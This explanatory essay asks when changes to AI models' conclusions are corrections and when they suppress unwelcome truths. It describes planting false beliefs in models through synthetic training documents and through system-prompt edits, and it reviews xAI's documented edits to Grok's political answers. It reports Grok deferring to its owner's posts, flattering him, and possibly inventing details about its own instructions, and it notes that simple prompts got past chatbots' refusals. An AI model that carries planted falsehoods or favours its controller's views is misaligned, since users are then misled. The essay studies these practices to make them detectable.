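# When Correcting an AI Model's Conclusions Becomes Suppression of Unwelcome Truths

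## How developers change a model's conclusions, and how a change can mislead

Developers of computer models regularly change what those models conclude. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers questions in prose; a climate model computes how far the planet will warm; an economic model computes what a law will cost. All of them make mistakes, and a developer who finds one ought to fix it. But developers also have preferences about the answers, as do the governments and customers they answer to, and a change can remove a correct conclusion that somebody did not want to hear. Developers often use the same tools in both cases, and sometimes even the person making the change cannot tell whether it fixes a mistake or removes a correct conclusion.

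A developer whose chatbot tells people to bake cakes at 450°F can correct it by generating many documents that give the usual temperature, 350°F, and training the model on them. Training on similar documents that say 450°F can make a chatbot that already gives the right temperature give the wrong one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The altered model gave the false temperature and used it in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. A drug's maker could pay a developer to use the same method to remove a true but unwelcome answer about the drug's side effects, and the training code would look exactly like code for correcting an error.

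*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that write by filling in blanked-out words, warns in its ethics statement that techniques for correcting outdated facts can also insert false ones. It recommends tracking where edits come from and having people oversee them.

The same technical step can serve correction or suppression, so the difference lies in the grounds for taking it. A *correction* is a change to a model that is justified by evidence that its output was wrong. *Suppression* is a change that removes or weakens a well-supported output because someone dislikes it, whether or not they admit that reason to themselves. An *unwelcome output* is an answer that those who control the model would prefer not to see, and it may be true or false. A developer's pleasure at a change does not prove suppression, since many unwelcome answers are wrong and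 removing them can be a correction. Neither definition of a change covers a developer who guesses, deleting an unwelcome answer without looking into it when there is little evidence for or against it.

A language model's own answer cannot show that a conclusion is well supported. The model learns by predicting text, so its answers depend on which claims appeared in its training documents and how often. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when documents conflict, models tend to favour the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy. In their own tests, they told the altered models that their latest training had contained something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. This made the false answers only slightly less common. They then had a second AI model argue against the false claim over four turns of conversation. For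 most kinds of claim, the altered model kept to its answer and often defended it with details from the invented documents.

A model's confidence and its persistence under questioning are therefore weak evidence that its answer is true. An answer is well supported when sources or data outside the model support it, such as measurements, court records, official statistics or replicated studies. This standard applies to critics as well as developers. A critic who shows that a chatbot's answer has changed still has to show that the evidence supported the old answer. Simulation models are a little different because their outputs follow from equations and data that specialists can inspect, so a warming figure from a good climate model is some evidence in itself. But the figure is no more reliable than the model's assumptions, which also have to be tested against observations.

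### The means of change

The earliest place developers can intervene in a chatbot is its training data. They choose which documents to include and exclude, and increasingly which to create. This can take little work. Slocum and colleagues wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim was true. A language model then came up with kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, wrote them, and criticised and revised its drafts. The researchers trained on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The ordinary pages were meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The same precaution would also make a dishonest developer's change harder to notice.

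The researchers planted 24 false claims in this way, one at a time, and the results depended on how plausible the claim was. The model mostly accepted claims that were wrong but sounded technical, such as "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane". It accepted an inverse cube law of gravity less fully. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it, and the researchers could still distinguish such claims from ordinary knowledge by measuring the model's internal activity. These results are reassuring about claims as implausible as the gravity law, but less so about disputed matters such as the size of an effect or the cost of a policy, where a false claim would be much more like the one about concrete.

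Slocum and colleagues also tried a more targeted method, which changes the particular weights tied to one fact. It worked poorly, and the edited model often got one consequence of the new fact right but missed the rest.

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned from its main body of text. People or other models grade sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers like the ones that scored well. Whoever writes the graders' instructions strongly influences which of several possible answers the model gives, how firmly it states them, and what caveats it adds. They can do this without making any factual claims in the instructions.

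Developers can change a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, far more easily than they can retrain a model. A new sentence takes effect at once, as users of the chatbot Grok found when its maker, xAI, rewrote its instructions on political topics. Slocum and colleagues had a strong model write 20 system prompts for each false claim, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the best. The prompted models applied the claim in related tasks, but they often dropped it when challenged, and their internal activity still represented it as false. Such a prompt changes what a model says more than what it has learned, and a user who pushes can sometimes get the older answer back. Claims planted through training are harder to dislodge. In Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, they survived extra thinking time.

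Developers can also change an answer without changing the model or its instructions. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and the developer decides which sites the search may return and in what order. Developers can add an output filter, a separate program that reads the finished answer and can block or replace it.

Outsiders see little of this. They can see refusals, the links that a chatbot cites, and the system prompt if the developer publishes it. They seldom see the sites that a search leaves out, the rules of a filter or the instructions to graders, and they see the training data least of all. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, gave an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and listed training data among the subjects on which companies are most closed. Some of that fall may come from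 new indicators and from companies scored for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. But Stanford (2025), in a summary of the index, called many of these areas consistently opaque over three years. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training datasets since January 2026. A summary is unlikely to settle the question here, because it might show that the developer used synthetic documents but not what 40,000 of them asserted.

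Developers can change a simulation model's conclusions in other ways. They can rewrite the code, which changes what the model represents, but more often they change its parameters. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres wide. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so the model represents them with a handful of adjustable numbers. Setting such numbers is *calibration*, and adjusting a model's settings or training to bring its outputs closer to a chosen target is *tuning*. A German group openly retuned a climate model that had warmed by about 7 K (7 degrees Celsius) for a doubling of carbon dioxide. An institution with many models can leave each one unchanged and give less weight to those with the most extreme results when it averages them. Someone can also override a model's output by hand, replacing the number it produced with another.

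Outsiders can often check these changes more easily than changes to chatbots. Many research groups publish their code and parameter values, and anyone with the separate results behind a weighted average can recalculate it with equal weights to see what difference the weighting made. Models inside governments and firms are less open. In either case, a manual override is the hardest of these changes to detect, because it leaves no trace unless someone keeps the original output.

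### What an accuracy score misses

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after a change is not enough to judge the change, as a small worked example shows.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions. The developer welcomes 500 of the answers and doesn't welcome the other 500. In each group 10% are wrong, so there are 50 errors per group and 900 right answers in all. The developer has a checker review only the unwelcome answers. The checker catches 90% of the errors in that group and wrongly reverses 10% of the right answers.

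The checker finds and reverses 45 of the 50 errors among the 500 unwelcome answers, but also reverses 45 of the 450 correct ones. Because these are yes/no questions, all 90 reversed answers become welcome ones, and 45 of them are wrong. The welcome answers already contained 50 errors that nobody looked for, so they now contain 95. Five errors remain among the unwelcome answers.

| | No checking | Checking unwelcome answers only | Checking both sides |
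|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers that are welcome | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that are unwelcome | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Welcome answers in total | 500 | 590 | 500 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but the direction of the errors has shifted from an even split to 95 against 5. If the checker had treated both sides alike, the score would still be 900, with 50 errors on each side. Because all three models have the same score, a reader who sees only the accuracy score cannot detect suppression. A user with the means to check the answers would find that the one-sidedly checked model is wrong on 19% of the 500 questions where the truth is unwelcome, and on 1% of those where it is welcome.

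The total stays at exactly 900 because of the numbers in the example. If *e* is the error rate on the checked side, *c* the share of errors that the checker catches and *f* the share of right answers that they wrongly reverse, accuracy doesn't change when *c* × *e* = *f* × (1 − *e*), and here both products are 0.09. A more careful checker, who wrongly reverses only 4% of right answers, raises the total to 927. The developer can then truthfully announce an improvement, although 68 of the 73 remaining errors favour the welcome side. The original checker would make a better model less accurate. If only 2% of answers were wrong to begin with, that checker would fix 9 of them, reverse 49 right ones, and lower the total from 980 to 940.

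Checking can also be partly one-sided. A checker who checks all the unwelcome answers and half of the welcome ones leaves a split of about 72 to 28, again with 900 answers right.

The checker does not lie in any of these versions. In the original example, the bias came from the choice of where to look for errors. All 90 reversals pleased the developer, and half of them were correct.

### The psychology of one-sided checking

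Psychologists have studied that choice for decades. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Daniel Gilbert's account in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, those hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence from cards with unflattering facts, which they turned over one at a time until they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him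 kept going in search of something good.

A follow-up from 1998 by Ditto and four colleagues varied the quality of the evidence. As Molden and Higgins describe it in *Motivated Thinking*, everyone in the experiment "tested positive" for a made-up enzyme, which half believed was good for their health and half believed was bad. The test's false-positive rate was either 10% or 0.05%. People with bad news largely dismissed the less reliable test and thought only somewhat better of the reliable one. People with good news did not check at all, and rated the test as highly valid in both cases. Molden and Higgins add that people judged unfavourable evidence much less critically when experimenters kept them mentally busy. Doubt takes effort, and people make that effort when they dislike the answer. Extra staff or time may therefore not lead developers to check welcome and unwelcome conclusions more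 evenly.

A serious objection to reading all this as bias is that a grave illness is rare as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to double-check an unlikely result. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) tried to separate the effect of a conclusion being unwelcome from the effect of its being unlikely. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory, which made mostly televisions, or a telephone factory. They could watch for as long as they liked and gained points for being right. Each had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points for being in it and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered, so answering wishfully gained them nothing.

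People still leaned towards the answer they wanted. They watched fewer items before concluding that they were in the good factory, and a smaller share of those items had to support the conclusion. They mistook 31% of bad factories for good ones and 25% of good factories for bad ones, the same kind of imbalance as in the 1,000 answers, but much smaller. The pattern was the same in a second study with 92 people. Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the decisions and found both a slight bias towards the answer people wanted before they saw any evidence and a tendency to give welcome evidence more weight. The weighting is the bigger problem because more evidence does not remove it.

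Participants in these experiments watched a conveyor belt and played for points, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a company with legal and financial interests at stake. The direction of the effect also varies. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, which used the same game, participants under threat needed less evidence than a control group to conclude that they were in the bad factory, but the threat did not change how much evidence they needed to conclude that they were in the good one. By extension, a developer in the middle of a scandal might be too quick to agree that the model was wrong, and drop sound answers because critics had complained about them.

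*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) presents a stronger form of the objection before arguing against it. In this form, a new claim that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence deserves more scrutiny, so people who are harder on claims they disagree with may be reasoning well. The example partly supports this. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are among the unwelcome answers and 20 are among the welcome ones. The same checker now raises the number of right answers from 900 to 930 if it checks only the unwelcome side, but leaves it at 900 if it checks both. Checking one side harder is the better policy when the errors are concentrated there, but the developer has to know that they are, which requires first examining a sample from both sides.

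Jettinghoff replies with experiments on what people count as evidence. Participants doubted good information that went against them, but they also counted anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert as evidence when these suited them, which is hard to explain as healthy caution. The tendency is not universal, since participants who disapproved of letting social and emotional goals sway their beliefs showed no self-serving bias in Jettinghoff's tests. Given a moral motive, however, even people who said they went by the evidence alone began to favour convenient anecdotes. This matters for AI developers because many of them describe changes to their models as protecting someone from harm.

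Ziva Kunda's review *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argues that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for them. This is a weak constraint on a developer looking at an unwelcome answer, because every model has known flaws, any of them might explain the answer away, and the developer knows them better than anyone. The developer can therefore be expected to have a plausible reason for a change whether or not it is a correction, so a plausible reason is not enough to show that it is one.

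### Five working questions

The questions below are original to this reference. They apply whether a developer or an outsider is examining the change, and whether a critic demands the change or a company makes it unprompted.

1. Was there independent evidence of error? It should come from outside the model, and it should have existed before the change. The fact that an answer was surprising, or embarrassing, is a reason to look for such evidence and cannot take its place.

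2. Would the developer have checked the opposite result as hard? Few developers can answer this honestly from memory. A written rule that predates the result is better, as is a random sample of welcome and unwelcome answers that a checker goes through without knowing which is which.

3. Did the developer repair the cause, or only the answer? Someone who has found a coding fault or a batch of bad documents can say what else the fault affected, and those other outputs should move as well. With a chatbot, outsiders can try the sort of test that Slocum and colleagues used, and ask about the consequences of a fact without mentioning the fact. A patch often fails there. Passing proves less, because false claims that entered through training passed too.

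4. Can outsiders compare the model with and without the change? For a simulation this means the original output next to the adjusted one, or the separate models next to the weighted average. For a chatbot it means access to the earlier version, or at least the old and new system prompts.

5. Did the changed model do better on held-out evidence, that is, on evidence that played no part in making the correction? A model that a developer has tuned to match a set of observations will match them, which says little about whether the change was right. The test should also report errors by direction. In the example of the 1,000 answers, a held-out test that gave only a total would have found nothing wrong, and one that separated the questions with welcome true answers from those with unwelcome ones would have found error rates of 1% and 19%.

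## xAI's changes to Grok's political answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It runs on Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag it under a post and get a short public reply. Musk has promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot and has often complained that Grok is too left-wing. During 2025 xAI rewrote Grok's political instructions many times, sometimes soon after Musk complained about an answer. Users could read many of the instructions, so outsiders can follow these changes more closely than with most chatbots.

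### February to May 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within a week its answers were embarrassing the company. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes several that users posted. When someone asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok put Donald Trump first. It also named Musk as the biggest source of misinformation. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and in other conversations Grok defended both men. xAI added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once staff had found the cause. Users lost little by this, because no evidence could have made that answer well supported.

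On 23 February users reported another line in the prompt, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a review of the year's incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that they had asked Grok to show its reasoning. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

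The line sorted sources by their conclusions. An instruction to discount badly researched sources would have affected Musk's critics and defenders alike, but this one told Grok to drop even strong sources that accused him and let it keep weak ones that cleared him. Even evidence that Grok's answer was wrong could not justify such a rule. The answer was only partly sound. There is no agreed measure of who is the "biggest" spreader of misinformation, so that claim was never well supported. But the instruction also removed evidence for the more modest claim that Musk spreads some falsehoods, which had better support. Czopek, for instance, describes Musk promoting unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

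By 13 April Grok had stopped naming either man and instead answered that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify. The Decoder got the same reply from Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rephrasing the question, and inferred that xAI had changed the answer on purpose. That is plausible, but the new answer was arguably more accurate. Grok also began to question the definition of misinformation, and it told users that the threat from climate change "depends on perspective and priorities", which is harder to defend. Asking the same question about Musk's opponents could have tested whether xAI had made Grok more careful in general or only about Musk.

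At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, that the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", circumvented the company's code review and violated its policies. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, records that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. This is weak evidence of the wording, because chatbots can invent details about their instructions. In at least one reply, Grok also mentioned that South African courts had called the claim "imagined". The users had not asked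 about South Africa, so the edit was not correcting Grok's answers to their questions.

xAI promised to bar staff from editing the prompt without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### The June complaint and the July prompts

In June a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive after it answered that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. That month Musk also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused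 millions of deaths. xAI may have discarded these, but the request was still one-sided checking, because Musk did not ask for true statements that his own supporters would dislike.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added lines to the prompt telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) reported one answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

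On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time, apologised and removed the "politically incorrect" prompt. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 11 July xAI told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

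Grok's answers changed as quickly as its prompts. On 8 July it gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". New England Public Media (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite theme of Musk's. Evidence cannot easily show either answer to be wrong, since the question asks for a judgement, but a developer who promises a new answer by the next morning has probably not looked for evidence.

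### Replaying the old prompts

Reporters at The New York Times tested the effect of these edits in an analysis published in September 2025. They asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions through Grok's API, which lets programmers query the model from their own software. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over the preceding months and collected thousands of answers.

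Under the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData, a statistics site, quotes the paper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That leaves at most about seven that had not moved.

The method can isolate the effect of a single change. A user who asks Grok the same question in May and in July might get different answers because xAI rewrote the prompt, retrained the model or changed what its searches return, or by chance. If a reporter sends the question many times to one model, first with the May prompt and then with the July prompt, any consistent difference comes from the prompt. The test is good evidence that xAI's instructions could shift Grok's political answers without any retraining.

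But a replay does not recreate what people saw on X. If xAI had updated the model since May, the reporters tested the May prompt on a later model. The replay also leaves out any output filters and undisclosed instructions xAI used. Nor can it show why someone wrote a line of the prompt. The best evidence of the motive is the timing of Musk's public complaints and promises.

The Times took the one-third of answers that moved left as a sign that Musk's control is limited. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar point to the paper. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes him as saying that Grok still criticises Musk every day. A short instruction such as "be politically incorrect" does not mention abortion or taxes, so its author cannot easily predict how it will affect Grok's answers on either.

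heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports another detail. The first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed it within days. This resembles the factory experiment in which people under threat needed less evidence to reach a bad conclusion. xAI may have overreacted to the scandal and then undone the overreaction, although one episode is little to go on.

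The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more "neutral", meaning close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, and the comparison supports the view that the instructions caused most of it. But eWeek notes that ChatGPT and Gemini lean left in most studies, so the test cannot show whether xAI moved Grok away from the political centre or towards it.

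It also cannot show whether Grok became less accurate. Most questions in a survey of ideology ask for opinions, and a model can change its opinion on the size of government without getting a fact wrong. US procurement rules now also require AI models to be politically neutral, but neutrality is a separate standard from truth. To tell a correction from suppression, someone has to check a factual answer that changed against the evidence.

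### The answer on political violence

The answer that annoyed Musk in June was at least partly factual. The Times's test included a related question about whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". After the early July prompt change, it replied that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

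The June answer, which Musk objected to, was about how deadly the violence is, and the July answer was about how many incidents there were. Although the answers look like opposites, both can be true, as some invented figures show.

| | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Group B | 60 | 15 | 0.25 |

Group B carries out 50% more attacks than group A, but group A kills four times as many people. If a chatbot reports only attacks or only deaths, its choice determines which group looks worse.

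Researchers' choices about what to count also affect the two measures differently. Including assaults and arson at protests can double the number of incidents while hardly changing the number of deaths. One mass shooting can add 20 deaths but only one incident. Both measures depend on the starting year and on the rule for classifying a killer with confused beliefs as left, right or neither. New attacks can change the result, so an answer that was right about one period may be wrong about a longer one. A good answer to the Times's question would give both counts and state the period and the definition of an attack.

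By this standard, the June answer was the better supported of the two. The Decoder writes that multiple studies support the claim that right-wing violence is deadlier. Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media" was about where Grok got the claim. It is not evidence that anyone miscounted the deaths, because accurate news coverage of a study is a poor reason to doubt it.

The July answer referred to "data and analysis" without naming any, so readers could not check it. It may be true under some definition of an incident, but even then it would not refute the June answer. It would also be an incomplete answer to the question of which side had been more violent, because it left out the deaths. The June claim would have been similarly incomplete if Grok had given it as a full answer to that question.

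It is harder to tell whether xAI suppressed the June answer. Under the replayed prompts, Grok went from giving no answer to blaming the left, but the question was different from the one in June, so the test does not show that Grok stopped describing right-wing violence as deadlier. To find out, the reporters would have had to ask specifically about deaths under both prompts. Musk did promise to change a supported answer without offering evidence against it, and the next set of instructions told Grok to distrust the kind of source he had blamed.

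### xAI's defence

Musk's complaint about the media has some merit. According to eWeek, researchers who find that chatbots lean left attribute this partly to the training text and partly to post-training that rewards "kind and fair" responses. Neither cause is evidence that left-leaning answers are correct. If many news outlets make the same mistake, a model trained on them will probably repeat it. Removing that mistake would be a correction, and telling the model to treat opinions in the press as biased is a reasonable place to start.

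But xAI does not seem to have been as suspicious of other sources. While xAI warned Grok about the media in its prompt, Musk was collecting training material from X users. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that posts on X can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. eWeek also reports that in one July update, xAI told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts. If xAI was concerned about unreliable sources, it had at least as much reason to check these as to check newspapers.

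xAI's second argument is that individual employees made the worst edits. In February Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports. Outsiders can't check this, but nothing in the record contradicts it, and xAI did reverse both the February and the May edits quickly. The explanation doesn't cover the changes that followed Musk's own promises in the summer. eWeek says that xAI blamed a rogue employee for the antisemitic posts as well, but Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please users, and a later account by the company blamed wording in the system prompt. It also reflects badly on xAI that twice in three months one person could change what a public chatbot told people about politics.

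The third argument is about openness. Users had read the prompt and caught the bad line, so Babuschkin wrote in February, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should." The Times also could not have run its test without access to old prompts. xAI was more open than some of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute notes that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its leading model but does not disclose the system prompt of its own chat service.

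The prompt was less open in February than this suggests. According to The Decoder, it included an instruction that Grok never reveal it. Babuschkin said this was to keep Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident. xAI began publishing the prompt regularly only after the May incident, and in July the public copy was incomplete. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it quoted a line from the prompt that it considered a cause: "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of published prompts and did not find the line. He pointed out that xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

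xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. When users asked it to take a side in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts and used them as a source. It did much the same on abortion and immigration, but not on a non-political question about the best type of mango. The Decoder found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to look up Musk's opinions, so even a complete record of the prompt would not have explained the behaviour. It probably came from training, and users noticed it only because the app displayed a log of the model's reasoning.

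xAI's response to this discovery counts in its favour. The company said that relying on Musk's views was wrong for a truth-seeking AI, and The Decoder (2025) quotes the new line in the prompt, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That edit went against the owner's apparent interest. It was also a patch on behaviour whose cause lay somewhere else, and it did not settle the matter. Gizmodo later reported that Grok had rated Musk as smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

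Published prompts therefore help outsiders find a line like the one from February, provided the published copy is complete and somebody reads it. They would not reveal a change to the training data or the ranking of search results.

### The election test of October 2026

Search results mattered a great deal in a study that the research group Convovo ran with Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. On 21 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the researchers asked xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Both models could search the web. The researchers asked three times about each race, giving only its name and telling the model to pick one candidate without hedging.

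In the headline result, Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time, excluding answers in which the model refused or chose someone from outside the two main parties. 林 (2026) went back to Convovo's published data in the Taiwanese report *AI也有政黨傾向？*, and the full counts can be calculated from the report's figures.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
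| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok chose a Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT chose a Democrat in 75%. Both leans are still very large, and GPT's is slightly larger, which gives some support to Musk's view of rival chatbots. The models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

Grok and GPT also drew on different sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok cited posts on X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also used non-partisan references such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to search for candidates' positions on health care and abortion,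 and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes looked up the Democrat and not the Republican. Grok more often compared the two, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy.

To see how much the searches mattered, the researchers switched them off for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and refused to choose in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends mainly on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

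A larger test without search supports the same conclusion. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. But the researchers also listed the candidates' names and parties in that test, which may have caused some of the refusals. The 30-race test avoids this problem but is small. Together, the tests make it likely that Grok's Republican picks depend on its searches, but they do not show why Grok searches as it does. xAI might have trained or instructed it to prefer certain sites, or built a search tool that ranks those sites highly.

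An instruction is possible because each request to Grok contained about 1,240 more tokens (roughly 900 English words) than the researchers had sent, even though they had written no system prompt. They could neither read nor remove this extra text. It may be political guidance, or it may only explain how to use the search tool. Either way, someone who now repeats the Times's experiment can't assume that Grok reads only the prompt they supply.

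OpenAI objected that a test through the API does not represent what people experience in ChatGPT, which it says is designed to be objective by default. The objection is partly right, because the consumer apps of both companies refused to answer Convovo's question. Novak (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote*, tried four major chatbots in November, including Grok and ChatGPT, and none would say directly how to vote. Novak also cites a survey in which 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the elections and 40% of those, or only about 3% of adults, asked whom to vote for. But Parikh says simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations. Other companies also build products on the API, and their users may never see the consumer app's safeguards.

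The study compares two models on one day, so it does not show that xAI changed anything. In November 2025 PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, complained that Grok recommended Democrats when given sample ballots. The two reports together do not establish that xAI has since reversed Grok's preference, because PJ Media described a few conversations in which an earlier Grok was asked different questions. Grok's answers to a sample ballot may have little in common with its answers to a race named in one line.

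A chatbot that refuses to name a candidate can also still lean to one side. Novak asked whether immigration is good for the United States. Grok said the issue has no simple yes or no answer, then called skilled, legal, "assimilating" immigration "a clear net positive" and listed the costs of large-scale low-skilled and illegal immigration, including lower wages and crime. ChatGPT mostly replied with questions that statistics cannot settle, such as how many people to admit each year. Novak thought Grok's answer resembled a more eloquent Musk, but the resemblance isn't evidence that the answer was wrong. Readers could check its claims about wages, crime and public spending against official statistics and published research, as they could the claim about political violence.

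## Chinese chatbots and answers the state forbids

xAI's motives for changing Grok are partly guesswork. Chinese developers restrict their chatbots under published rules, so outsiders know at least one reason why a Chinese chatbot avoids the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. It is harder to tell whether a particular bad answer comes from those rules, from gaps in the text the model learned from, or from an ordinary mistake.

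### The rules for public AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. According to an official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their services must not produce obscenity, ethnic hatred, support for terrorism, or false and harmful information. They also must not harm the nation's image or incite people to overthrow the socialist system.

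Before launching a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that 238 services completed the registration in 2024. A provider that later finds illegal content must stop the output and repair the model, for example through further training. The regulator checks compliance, and during a campaign from April to July 2025 it announced that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

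In the question-and-answer text, the government says generative AI has brought economic opportunities, but also false information, misuse of personal data, data security problems and discrimination. The Measures put existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy into practice, and the government says they protect national security and the public interest.

Some of these are good reasons to correct a chatbot. One that invents a criminal record for a named person needs fixing in any country, and the Measures also require providers to make output more accurate. But the ban on harming the nation's image has nothing to do with accuracy. A true account of a famine or a massacre harms a government's image, and it may do more damage than a false one because the government cannot refute it.

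The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how to test for compliance. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft it. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, including harm to the national image. A catalogue lists the standard as recommended, under the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), so it may not bind developers by itself. But it is meant to support registration, and a developer who ignores it presumably takes a risk.

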